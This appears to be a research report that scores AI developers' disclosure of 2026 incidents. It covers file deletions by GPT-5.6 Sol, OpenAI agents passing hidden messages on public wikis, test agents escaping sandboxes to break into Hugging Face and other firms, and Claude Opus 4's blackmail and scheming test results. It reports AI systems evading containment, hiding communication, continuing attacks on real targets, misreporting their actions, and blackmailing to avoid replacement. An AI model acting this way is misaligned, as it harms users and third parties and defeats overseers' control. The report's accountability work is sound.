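Calculating a rate from complaints requires the number of sessions and the share of victims who complain in public. In an invented example, five complaints would mean a rate of 1 in 100,000 if half of all victims complained and there were a million sessions, but 1 in 20 if only 1% complained and there were 10,000 sessions. Sottiaux gave neither number. Sam Altman called Sol's growth "insane" in a post of 14 July, which The Indian Express also quotes, but he gave no figure.

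Many deletions probably go unreported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how coding agents handle files, notes that users have no record of what a command changed, and that the agent may lack that information too. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A missing home directory is hard to overlook, but someone who loses a single old folder may not notice for months, and may then blame something else.

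Dozens of news articles about the same three people can look like a wave of incidents. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that refers to "significant data loss" and users affected globally. It gives no count of victims or sessions.

The complaints can't show that Sol is worse than earlier models either. Lemos wrote that this had never happened to him with any other model, but in the Windows forum thread another user described losing 700 GB while using what they called "GPT Codex 5.4". If three times as many people use a new model, complaints will triple even if the rate per user stays the same.

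OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing, for each model, the number of Codex sessions in each permission mode and how many of them involved the agent deleting files that the user wanted to keep. It should count deletions from command logs, since users who don't notice a deletion won't report it. Reviewers would then have to check a sample, because the logs don't show whether the user wanted a file deleted.

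The breakdown by permission mode matters because the overall deletion rate can understate the risk in sessions without protections. If 5% of sessions run without protections and all the deletions happen in them, the rate in those sessions is 20 times the overall rate. Any comparison with GPT-5.5 should also use the same mode and similar tasks.

Even complete data would not show whether rates are "low" until OpenAI defined the word with a number. If OpenAI claimed a rate of 1 deletion in 100,000 unprotected sessions, 60 deletions in a million such sessions would be enough to class the claim as underweighted under the ratio test. It would take about 300,000 such sessions with no deletions to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than claimed.

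### Accurate or underweighted?

Only some of the reports count as confirmed. OpenAI has acknowledged that Sol deleted home directories, but Lemos's database report remains pending because the published evidence is a screenshot and Sottiaux's explanation does not cover the database. The confirmed finding is relevant to two of OpenAI's claims, one about what Sol might do and one about how often it might do it, and these have to be scored as separate cases.

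There is a strong case for classifying what Sol might do as "accurately disclosed". OpenAI had warned of careless and destructive actions beyond the task, named the deletion of important data as a possible result, and published an example in which Sol destroyed the wrong things. In that example Sol knowingly substituted other machines, whereas in the later fault it mistook a folder, but a competent reader of the card would still have expected Sol to delete things it should not. The severity also matches, since permanently losing important data and losing a home directory without backups are both lasting harm to one person.

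A critic could fairly say that OpenAI made the warning easy to miss. The summary pairs it with a reassurance, and the advice to supervise comes many pages later. In its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI promised "our most robust safety stack to date" and described protections against risky requests and repeated misuse, but these would not help a user whose harmless request ends in a deletion. The presentation does not change the class, because the scheme compares the finding with everything the developer had said. If placement and tone counted, scorers could disagree about whether the same warning was prominent enough.

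The better argument for "underweighted" concerns OpenAI's decisions. The company knew that Sol took more level 3 actions than its predecessor, yet it dropped the cautious prompting and offered a mode in which one wrong command could erase a computer's files. OpenAI advises users to supervise Sol, but that helps little in this mode because `rm -rf` can delete files before the user has read the command. Sottiaux conceded that Sol should not behave this way even in that mode, and he proposed further safeguards within a week of the release.

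However, the "underweighted: decision" code does not apply. It requires that the developer broke its own published rule or provided no safeguard against a problem it rated as serious. OpenAI had provided a sandbox and auto review, and in the cases it described, users were running without them. This judgement would be weaker if home directories were also deleted while the protections were on, which Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" does not rule out.

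The first case therefore counts as accurately disclosed, with a note that the decision to offer full access is disputed. The second case, which concerns the claim that absolute rates remain low, is not scorable.

OpenAI discovered the general problem and published it on the day the first outside partners got the model, so the discovery lag is zero. The withholding interval is unknown because OpenAI did not say when it first noticed the behaviour. A user discovered the home-directory fault. The public learned of it between 10 and 13 July, one to four days after the general release, or 14 to 17 days after the preview if the partners had the same version. OpenAI acknowledged it by 16 July, and nothing published so far indicates that the company knew of this fault before its users did.

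## OpenAI's agents on public wikis: an episode outsiders reported first

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on web research tasks began leaving messages for one another on other people's websites. They mostly used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents shared answers there, apparently because their tasks had a time limit. The public learned of the posts from outside researchers, and OpenAI confirmed the episode a day later. In Sol's case, by contrast, OpenAI had warned of destructive actions before users complained.

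### From the first edit to the acknowledgement

The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, of the Nightingale Collective. Most of the dates below come from their report. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarised the report on the day it appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first edit |
|---|---|---|
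| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki's practice page | 0 |
| 24 May | Agents first write to DseWiki | 13 |
| 2 June | A moderator removes what looks like spam | 22 |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits in a week | 36 |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network browse the wiki | 41 |
| 22 June | The editing stops | 42 |
| 1 to 2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits | 51 to 52 |
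| Late August | The researchers find the posts | About 102 to 112 |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish | 116 |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode | 117 |

The discovery lag is 116 days, counted from the first known edit to 4 September, when public knowledge begins. Nobody outside OpenAI has identified the model, so there is no release date to count from. Counting from the first edit on DseWiki would give 103 days. The posts were on public pages all that time, but a stranger who came across them would have seen lists of links and odd messages, not an account of what OpenAI's agents were doing.

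### How the researchers found the posts

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the researchers began checking whether other agents had left traces on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, to list kinds of website where agents with restricted web access might still be able to write, and then to give examples of each. Its answers included old wikis. After finding DseWiki, the researchers rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history and published the data for others to check.

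Some of the evidence for a link to OpenAI was weak. About half the agents used names that suggested the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many others use. The visits from OpenAI's network, one day before the editing stopped, were better evidence. When TechSpot covered the report, it still said the link lacked independent confirmation. OpenAI's acknowledgement then settled the question for DseWiki.

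The published counts differ mainly because they cover different sites. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the first news report, gave a minimum of 15,000 edits on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE gives about 17,000 posts on DseWiki and about 18,000 across all the sites in the researchers' report.

SiliconANGLE reports 18,000 posts and 3,700 names. The published dataset has 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot, so it probably leaves out part of what the researchers reconstructed. US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about nearly 20,000 posts on the German site, but that figure seems to be the total for all sites, rounded up.

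### What OpenAI had already published

In a statement on 5 September, OpenAI cited three earlier documents that it said had reported "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue* reprints the statement in full.

The first is a March post about monitoring coding agents inside the company. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of coding runs and that about 1,000 conversations had set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests. The second is the GPT-5.6 system card, which warned that Sol sometimes got around restrictions and acted outside its task. The third is *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, in which OpenAI reported that a model trained for long tasks had shown "novel failures"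 during limited internal use. The company said it had paused access and built new tests.

The closest passage is in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, which OpenAI did not cite. OpenAI wrote that it had discovered "rare cases" in which agents "found ways to collaborate via side channels during training". Typically, one agent left a note in "some external system", and others found it and began to use the same system to communicate. OpenAI illustrated this with an invented message in which an agent gives the answer to one question and asks for the answer to another. It called the example "highly representative of the behavior we saw".

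This describes the wiki posts well, but OpenAI did not name a website in that passage or say that any of the external systems belonged to strangers. The message board it described in most detail was on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Two more documents came out just before the researchers' report. In a 31 August reply to members of Congress, OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote. Two days later, Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had neither described nor counted these activities. His office linked to the reply in a press release that day (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), so the footnote counts as prior disclosure, but readers could not have worked out from it what had happened. The Astra documents of 3 September concern another model. OpenAI warned in them that Astra's written reasoning reveals much less about possible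 misbehaviour, which is a different problem from posting on other people's websites.

### Two accounts of the silence

Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted to examine agents' activity more widely, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. Nolan (2026) later wrote, in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board*, that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. Nolan was summarising the Reuters article, which does not make that claim, so a scorer should use the Reuters wording.

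An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident" and said the company had acted in good faith. Willison called the denial "quite narrow". It does not address whether officials had known for weeks, or whether anyone other than the lawyers had resisted a wider inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

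The spokesperson also said that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report about it. METR (2026) published its own investigation of the attack, which looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Earlier incidents from training were outside its scope, so it would not have covered the wiki episode either.

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 5 September. It said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it quickly, but had historically treated misalignment as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards. It considered the wiki episode similar to misalignment it had already shared. The company conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand and said it would share a reporting framework in the coming weeks.

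That explains why OpenAI issued no urgent notice in June, but not why it left the episode out of its research publications. Between 22 June and 4 September it published two versions of the GPT-5.6 card, the July post, the August report and the Astra card, and it could have described the wiki in any of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, called the silence a cover-up in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*. His best evidence is OpenAI's reply to Congress, because he reads one of the lawmakers' questions as clearly covering incidents like this one. Willison could not see why OpenAI would try to hide an episode when the evidence was on public websites.

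Mowshowitz also quotes Von Arx, who doubted that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki episode. That is speculative, since OpenAI could have tightened its controls without telling the public. But even inside the company, information did not always reach the right people. In August, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, and that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July had not known about it.

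### The score

OpenAI confirmed the finding when it wrote that its agents "wrote to several internet sites". It is harder to tell whether OpenAI had named the problem beforehand.

It could reasonably be argued that this kind of behavior had already been disclosed, which would make the case "underweighted". By 26 August, readers knew that agents in training had collaborated through external systems and that other agents had broken into real companies, which is worse than filling a wiki with messages. A competent reader might have suspected that agents had also posted on public websites. The Nightingale researchers evidently thought it possible, since they searched for such posts.

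Still, "undisclosed" is the better class, because a reader of OpenAI's publications might have thought this behaviour worth checking for but would not have expected it. OpenAI had described the Hugging Face attack as the result of hacking tests with reduced safeguards, while the agents on the wiki had harmless research questions. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the new findings suggested such behaviour might not be confined to cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's publications gave the owner of an old wiki no reason to check it for the company's agents.

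Scorers could make almost any event "undisclosed" by defining the problem narrowly enough. In Sol's case, the general warning about deletions covered an unforeseen way of deleting files, because the harm was the same and the people at risk were the users OpenAI had warned. The wiki's owners, by contrast, were not OpenAI's customers and had never agreed to join its tests. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported on 9 September that Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, had still not heard from the company.

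OpenAI's separate claim of "rare cases" cannot be scored, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks the agents had. The eighteen thousand posts may come from a small share of those tasks. The August passage may also concern different models.

The main case has the sub-code "known to the developer" because OpenAI wrote that it "considered" the episode similar to ones it had shared. This wording strongly suggests that OpenAI had assessed the episode before outsiders published. Reuters' two sources support this reading.

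The withholding interval is 75 days if it begins with the visits on 21 June. The agents stopped suddenly the next day, which makes it likely that the visitors understood what was happening, though the visits alone do not prove it. If the interval begins when officials learned of the episode "weeks" before 4 September, it could be as short as about 14 days. Both dates could be right if staff stopped the agents in June and senior officials heard about it only later. The record should give the whole range until OpenAI supplies a date, which Blumenthal asked it to do by 24 September.

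Nolan also reports that the European Commission had received OpenAI's incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Even if the report arrived in June, it would not shorten the interval, because the public could not read it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event.

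### Whether the moderator discovered it

DseWiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, 94 days before the researchers published. The wiki's operator later spent hours cleaning up. Crediting the discovery to someone who came across the same posts in August may seem unfair.

However, a discoverer has to recognise the problem, in this case that a developer's agents were acting outside their instructions. The posts looked to the moderator like the spam that open wikis often attract. The names that mentioned OpenAI were a clue, but spammers also use false names. The moderator therefore counts as the first outsider to notice the behaviour, but not as its discoverer. The record should still include the date, because outsiders could have identified the agents about three months earlier if the moderator had known whom to ask about the traffic.

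OpenAI probably discovered the activity first, as its staff appear to have recognised it by 21 or 22 June. The Nightingale researchers found it independently about two months later and were the first to make it public. If OpenAI showed that those visits had another explanation and that its officials learned of the episode only after the researchers did, the discoverer entry would change to "independent researcher", but the discovery lag would stay at 116 days.

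### Websites with no confirmed link to OpenAI

Other people soon found similar posts elsewhere. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Those they spoke to agreed on more than 10 further sites, though Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 and Von Arx's group counted 23. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a volunteer group that had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, most of them not yet linked to any company. Axios adds that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, but the company's statement refers to "several" sites without naming them.

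The investigators searched for text that also appeared on DseWiki, for similar usernames, and for posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. A long identical passage from the same week is strong evidence that the same group of agents wrote both posts, while a shared topic is much weaker evidence. Anyone has been able to copy text from the published data since 4 September, so a match should count only if the site's own records show that the post was made before then.

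These sites belong in the existing case, each listed as pending until OpenAI names it or logs connect it to the company's agents. Giving each site its own case would count one omission by OpenAI two dozen times. Many investigators started from the same DseWiki data and could have made the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. If a site turns out to have hosted another developer's agents, it becomes a case for that developer.

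Confirming a site could also change the dates of the activity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that Byrd said newer findings pointed to activity before and after the period in the original report. If someone confirms posts from before 11 May, the discovery lag will be longer than 116 days.

The same article includes a finding that needs its own case. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to retrieve public crime statistics from an FBI site. If someone confirms this, the scorer should compare it with OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack, which described agents using other people's credentials.

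## Break-ins during cyber tests at four developers

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. A typical test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do. They rely on the test environment to keep the model off the internet, but in all four cases the models got online.

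No customer had these models in their test configuration, so the discovery lag starts with the first break-in rather than with a release date.

| Developer | First break-in | First noticed by | Developer knew | Public | Discovery lag | Withholding interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (attack on Hugging Face) | 11 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic | April | Anthropic | 23 to 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days | 6 to 7 days |
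| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Probably late July | 5 August | Unknown | Probably at least 5 days |
| Google | May | Unknown | Probably by late July | 18 September | 110 to 140 days | Probably at least 49 days |

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that "an autonomous AI agent system" had carried it out. It did not say whose system it was.

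OpenAI (2026) supplied the name on 21 July. Right after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, it wrote that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is misleading. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the alert that its team investigated came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

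The discoverer is therefore Hugging Face, an affected third party. Unlike the moderator of the German wiki, it recognised that an AI agent was responsible. The date of public knowledge is less obvious, because anyone could read about the break-in from 16 July, but nobody outside the two companies could have known it involved OpenAI's models until 21 July. The record should use 21 July and note that using 16 July would shorten the lag to five days.

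OpenAI published one day after it learned of the break-in, but it had known for much longer that its agents could get out of their test environment. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents in a cyber test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among several signs that the company missed or did not act on. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July.

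If a scorer treats the escapes as a separate case, the withholding interval is 24 days counted from the June alarm, or about 56 days counted from the May observation. Both figures depend on OpenAI's account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

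### The card of 9 July and the attack two days later

OpenAI wrote in the summary of the GPT-5.6 card that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but that in testing they were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Two days later, agents that included copies of Sol were inside Hugging Face's servers. The claim looks badly wrong, but a scorer first has to establish which model did what and whether Hugging Face was a hardened target.

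OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, encouraged a harsh reading because it attributed the attack to "a combination of OpenAI models", including Sol and a more capable pre-release model. According to the August report, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release found the way in and carried out the main chain of the intrusion. That model was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

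Sol's part was smaller. One Sol agent repeated an attack that the research model had already worked out and ran code on one server, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Other Sol agents read protected data with a credential from the agents' shared message board, or copied some private data into a public dataset. This fits the statement that Sol could carry out parts of an attack, but doesn't prove it, because Sol agents might have found a way in themselves if the research model had not found one first.

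The target is also hard to compare with those used in testing. OpenAI's evidence for the claim came mostly from attempts on widely used, well-defended software such as browsers, in which Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity. Irregular, which also tested Sol for the card, found that it still had limitations against hardened targets. More worryingly, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts in AISI's testing. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it was already inside and had been told to attack.

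Hugging Face falls somewhere between these targets. Its security team caught the intruders, and the agents needed previously unknown flaws to get in, which suggests it was well defended. But the agents also used valid login credentials that people had left exposed online. OpenAI's definitions of its risk levels mention both "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" targets without explaining the difference.

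The claim about Sol's ability is therefore not scorable. There is a reasonable argument for "underweighted", but it relies on another model's conduct to judge a claim about Sol. The argument is that the two models were of similar size, and that OpenAI wrote on 21 July that the incident implied that capabilities seen in AISI's tests "do apply in real-world settings". Someone could settle the claim by running Sol alone, with the same safeguards off, against a copy of Hugging Face's systems as they were on 11 July.

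The harsh reading does identify a weakness in the card. OpenAI published the card four days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service during a test on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The card reports Sol's ExploitGym results but does not mention the takeover. At least one of the agents involved ran on the research model, so OpenAI could say that the takeover did not belong in a card about GPT-5.6. But readers then had no document in which to look for it, because OpenAI publishes cards for models it releases and the research model was for internal use.

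#### Two more cases from the same attack

The card's account of an AISI test was a closer warning than its sentence about hardened targets. AISI had given Sol an impossible task, and Sol used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at AISI. A competent reader would have expected from this that Sol might use other people's services during a test. But the AISI incident belongs on the lowest step of the severity ladder, or at most the second, while publishing a company's private data belongs on the third, lasting harm to one organisation. Sol's case is therefore "underweighted: size".

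The class compares severity and does not imply that anyone lied. It applies here even though OpenAI reported AISI's incident accurately and never promised that nothing worse would happen.

"Undisclosed" is the best class for the research model. OpenAI's post of 20 July had mentioned "novel failures" in a model trained for long tasks, and a scorer who read this as a warning about break-ins would choose "underweighted" instead. The sub-code is "known to the developer", though OpenAI had known for only one day when it published.

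A scorer working on 22 July would probably have got some of this wrong, because OpenAI had not yet separated the two models' roles. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that later changes to a company's claims are not a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates them and makes them openly. Changes to scores should also be dated and made openly.

### Anthropic searched its own records

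Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so there were three victims. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the first day of the review, identified all three incidents on the second, told the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.

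The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Without the review, they might never have become public. However, the earliest break-in dated from April, and the evidence had been in Anthropic's records since then. Most of the delay in disclosure came before anyone at the company looked at those records. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular, which had built the test environment, could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

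The causes also differed. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, while Anthropic's models had an open connection because of a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. These models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. This fairly describes how the models got out, but it explains less of what one of them did next. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real and continued the attack. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

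The other two models behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it wasn't. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. Each model's conduct therefore needs its own case, even though the same misconfiguration let all three reach real systems. Anthropic saw a possible trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but warned that three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence for it.

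The provisional class is "undisclosed" because the July post cites no earlier warning that a model under test might enter real systems. It refers to the Mythos 5 card only for its list of cyber tests. If one of Anthropic's cards contained such a warning, that model's case would move to "underweighted".

In a later assessment, Anthropic raised its count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner, and reported that a much wider search had found no others as severe. The assessment also mentions, but does not cover, a further incident that AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

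### Meta and Google

Meta's case has the fewest known dates. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August a Meta spokesperson confirmed a break-in, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes from CNN. The statement refers only to one of Meta's models. A Reuters report carried by The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), attributes the model's name to The Information, which published Mann's article.

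A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treats the event as Meta's own disclosure. But the word "confirmed" in CNN's report suggests that journalists may have had the story first. If so, the record should credit The Information with making the event public, though probably not with discovering it. The severity is also uncertain, because Mann's source did not say whether the changes to another company's systems were trivial or serious.

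Google's break-ins happened in May, also in a test run by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed them on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* published the story. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI companies without a disclosed security lapse, according to Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

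Irregular says it notified all the affected AI companies in late July, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Anthropic says it told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and that neither it nor Irregular had known of the open connection before Anthropic's review. If both are right, Irregular told Google between 27 and 31 July, and Google said nothing in public for 49 to 53 days, which is between a third and a half of the discovery lag. If Google's staff had noticed something in May, the withholding interval would be longer.

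Google has a better defence on severity than on timing. Google says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified the companies as real, did no harm, and was not misaligned. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three organisations knew. Private warnings protect the victims, but they do not help anyone judge Google's models. A company may also need to delay publication so that victims can make repairs, though Anthropic published within a week without naming its victims.

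Google's case is provisionally classed as "undisclosed", with the sub-code "known to the developer", because Google had already dealt with the victims and with Irregular before it confirmed the story. Meta's case is also provisionally "undisclosed", but with the sub-code "not established". Meta probably knew before 5 August, given Irregular's statement, but a contractor's general statement doesn't meet the rule for "known".

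### Similar break-ins, different scores

| Case | Class | What the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sol's ability to attack hardened targets | Not scorable | Does not apply |
| OpenAI: Sol entering outside systems during tests | Underweighted: size | Does not apply |
| OpenAI: research model entering outside systems | Undisclosed | Known for 1 day |
| Anthropic: three models entering outside systems | Undisclosed (provisional) | Known for 6 to 7 days |
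| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 entering an outside system | Undisclosed (provisional) | Not established |
| Google: Gemini entering outside systems | Undisclosed (provisional) | Known, probably for at least 49 days |

Sol's case, in the second row, is "underweighted" only because OpenAI had published AISI's observation. The classes describe what readers could have known, so the label doesn't mean that OpenAI handled its case worse than companies that had disclosed nothing. "Underweighted" is usually the better of the two results.

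Anthropic's and Google's cases are in the same class, but Anthropic's go into the separate count for problems that a developer found and published itself. A newspaper made Google's case public, and Irregular or Anthropic probably discovered it.

The discovery lags are poor evidence of how hard each problem was to find. Suppose one of Anthropic's models had broken into a company on 20 April and another had done so on 20 July. A single review on 30 July would have found both, but the lags would be 101 days and 10 days. The withholding interval would be the same for both, so it is the fairer measure of how a company handles what it finds.

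### One evaluator behind several cases

Irregular ran the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* adds a separate OpenAI incident in Irregular's environment, which OpenAI reported on 4 August. An Irregular spokesperson said Meta's incident came from the same issue as Anthropic's, and Irregular later said the same of Google's. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own environment, so it does not belong in this group. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* does not make this distinction and traces all the incidents known at the time to Irregular.

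The four Irregular cases should count roughly once as evidence about test environments because the developers shared an evaluator. They are weaker evidence that the whole industry is careless than four independent cases would be. Suppose an evaluator has a 2% chance of leaving such a connection open in a given year. If four developers each used a different evaluator, the chance that all four would have the problem would be about 1 in 6 million. If they all used the same one, it could be as high as 1 in 50.

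The four cases still contain some separate evidence about each developer. Any of the four could have checked the connection beforehand or read its logs afterwards, and none is known to have caught the fault before late July. Each also decided when to publish, though these decisions influenced one another, because once Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, journalists could ask Irregular's other customers. ITPro noted that Irregular listed Google as a customer before Google's case became public.

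Hugging Face's notice helped OpenAI identify its own agents, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and that review probably led Irregular to warn Meta and Google. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, every lag in the first table would probably be longer.

Each case should therefore have a label for its cause, with totals given both by case and by cause. The Irregular cases share one label, and the Hugging Face attack has another. The AISI cases also need careful labeling, because AISI's tests produced incidents with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic that may have had different causes.

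Counting victims would not solve the problem, because the same company may be counted twice. Anthropic first reported three victims, Meta one and Google three, for a total of seven. But Anthropic and Google each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. If Irregular used the same exercise for both, their models may have broken into the same company. Neither developer has named its victims, so their reports can't be compared to check.

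News databases can inflate the numbers further. The OECD's incident monitor has at least three entries that cover Meta's break-in: *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), and a joint entry for three developers, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). The AI-generated summaries are also inconsistent, since one mentions changes to the victim's systems and another states that no damage occurred.

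Irregular's own statements also need care. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (7 August 2026) quoted its assurance that there were no "current open issues". This could have been true of the test environment, but Google's case was still secret. Irregular also wrote in its post-mortem that it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems. Its customers are the AI companies, and Professor Woodward told The Record that the sentence was probably true as intended but could mislead because of its place in the report. An evaluator's statement can help date or confirm a case, but it does not count as disclosure by the developer.

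## Claude Opus 4: alarming test behaviour that the developer published itself

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most powerful model, on 22 May 2025, and on the same day published evidence that the model would resort to blackmail in a test. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticised because the cards for their latest models were late or missing. Because Anthropic disclosed the behaviour itself, a scorer has to check whether outsiders saw the same behaviour and whether the reassurances Anthropic published with it were sound.

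### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The company released Opus 4 with biological safeguards as a precaution. The card was Anthropic's first to include a broad alignment assessment, meaning a search for hidden goals, deception and similar faults.

In one group of tests, Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace Opus 4 and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model's standing instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

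Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied the new system's values were different. Earlier models also used blackmail, but less often. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

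Anthropic also called extreme actions of this kind "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. This is consistent with the 84% rate, because "rare" refers to how seldom testers could produce such behaviour at all, while 84% is how often Opus 4 blackmails someone once it is in this scenario. If a comparable situation arose in one of every 10 million real tasks (an invented figure), a rate of 84% would mean about eight blackmail attempts in 100 million tasks.

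Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot, a version of the model saved partway through training. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it to reach a goal, and found more of it than in any other model it had studied. The snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally", and Anthropic printed this advice in the card.

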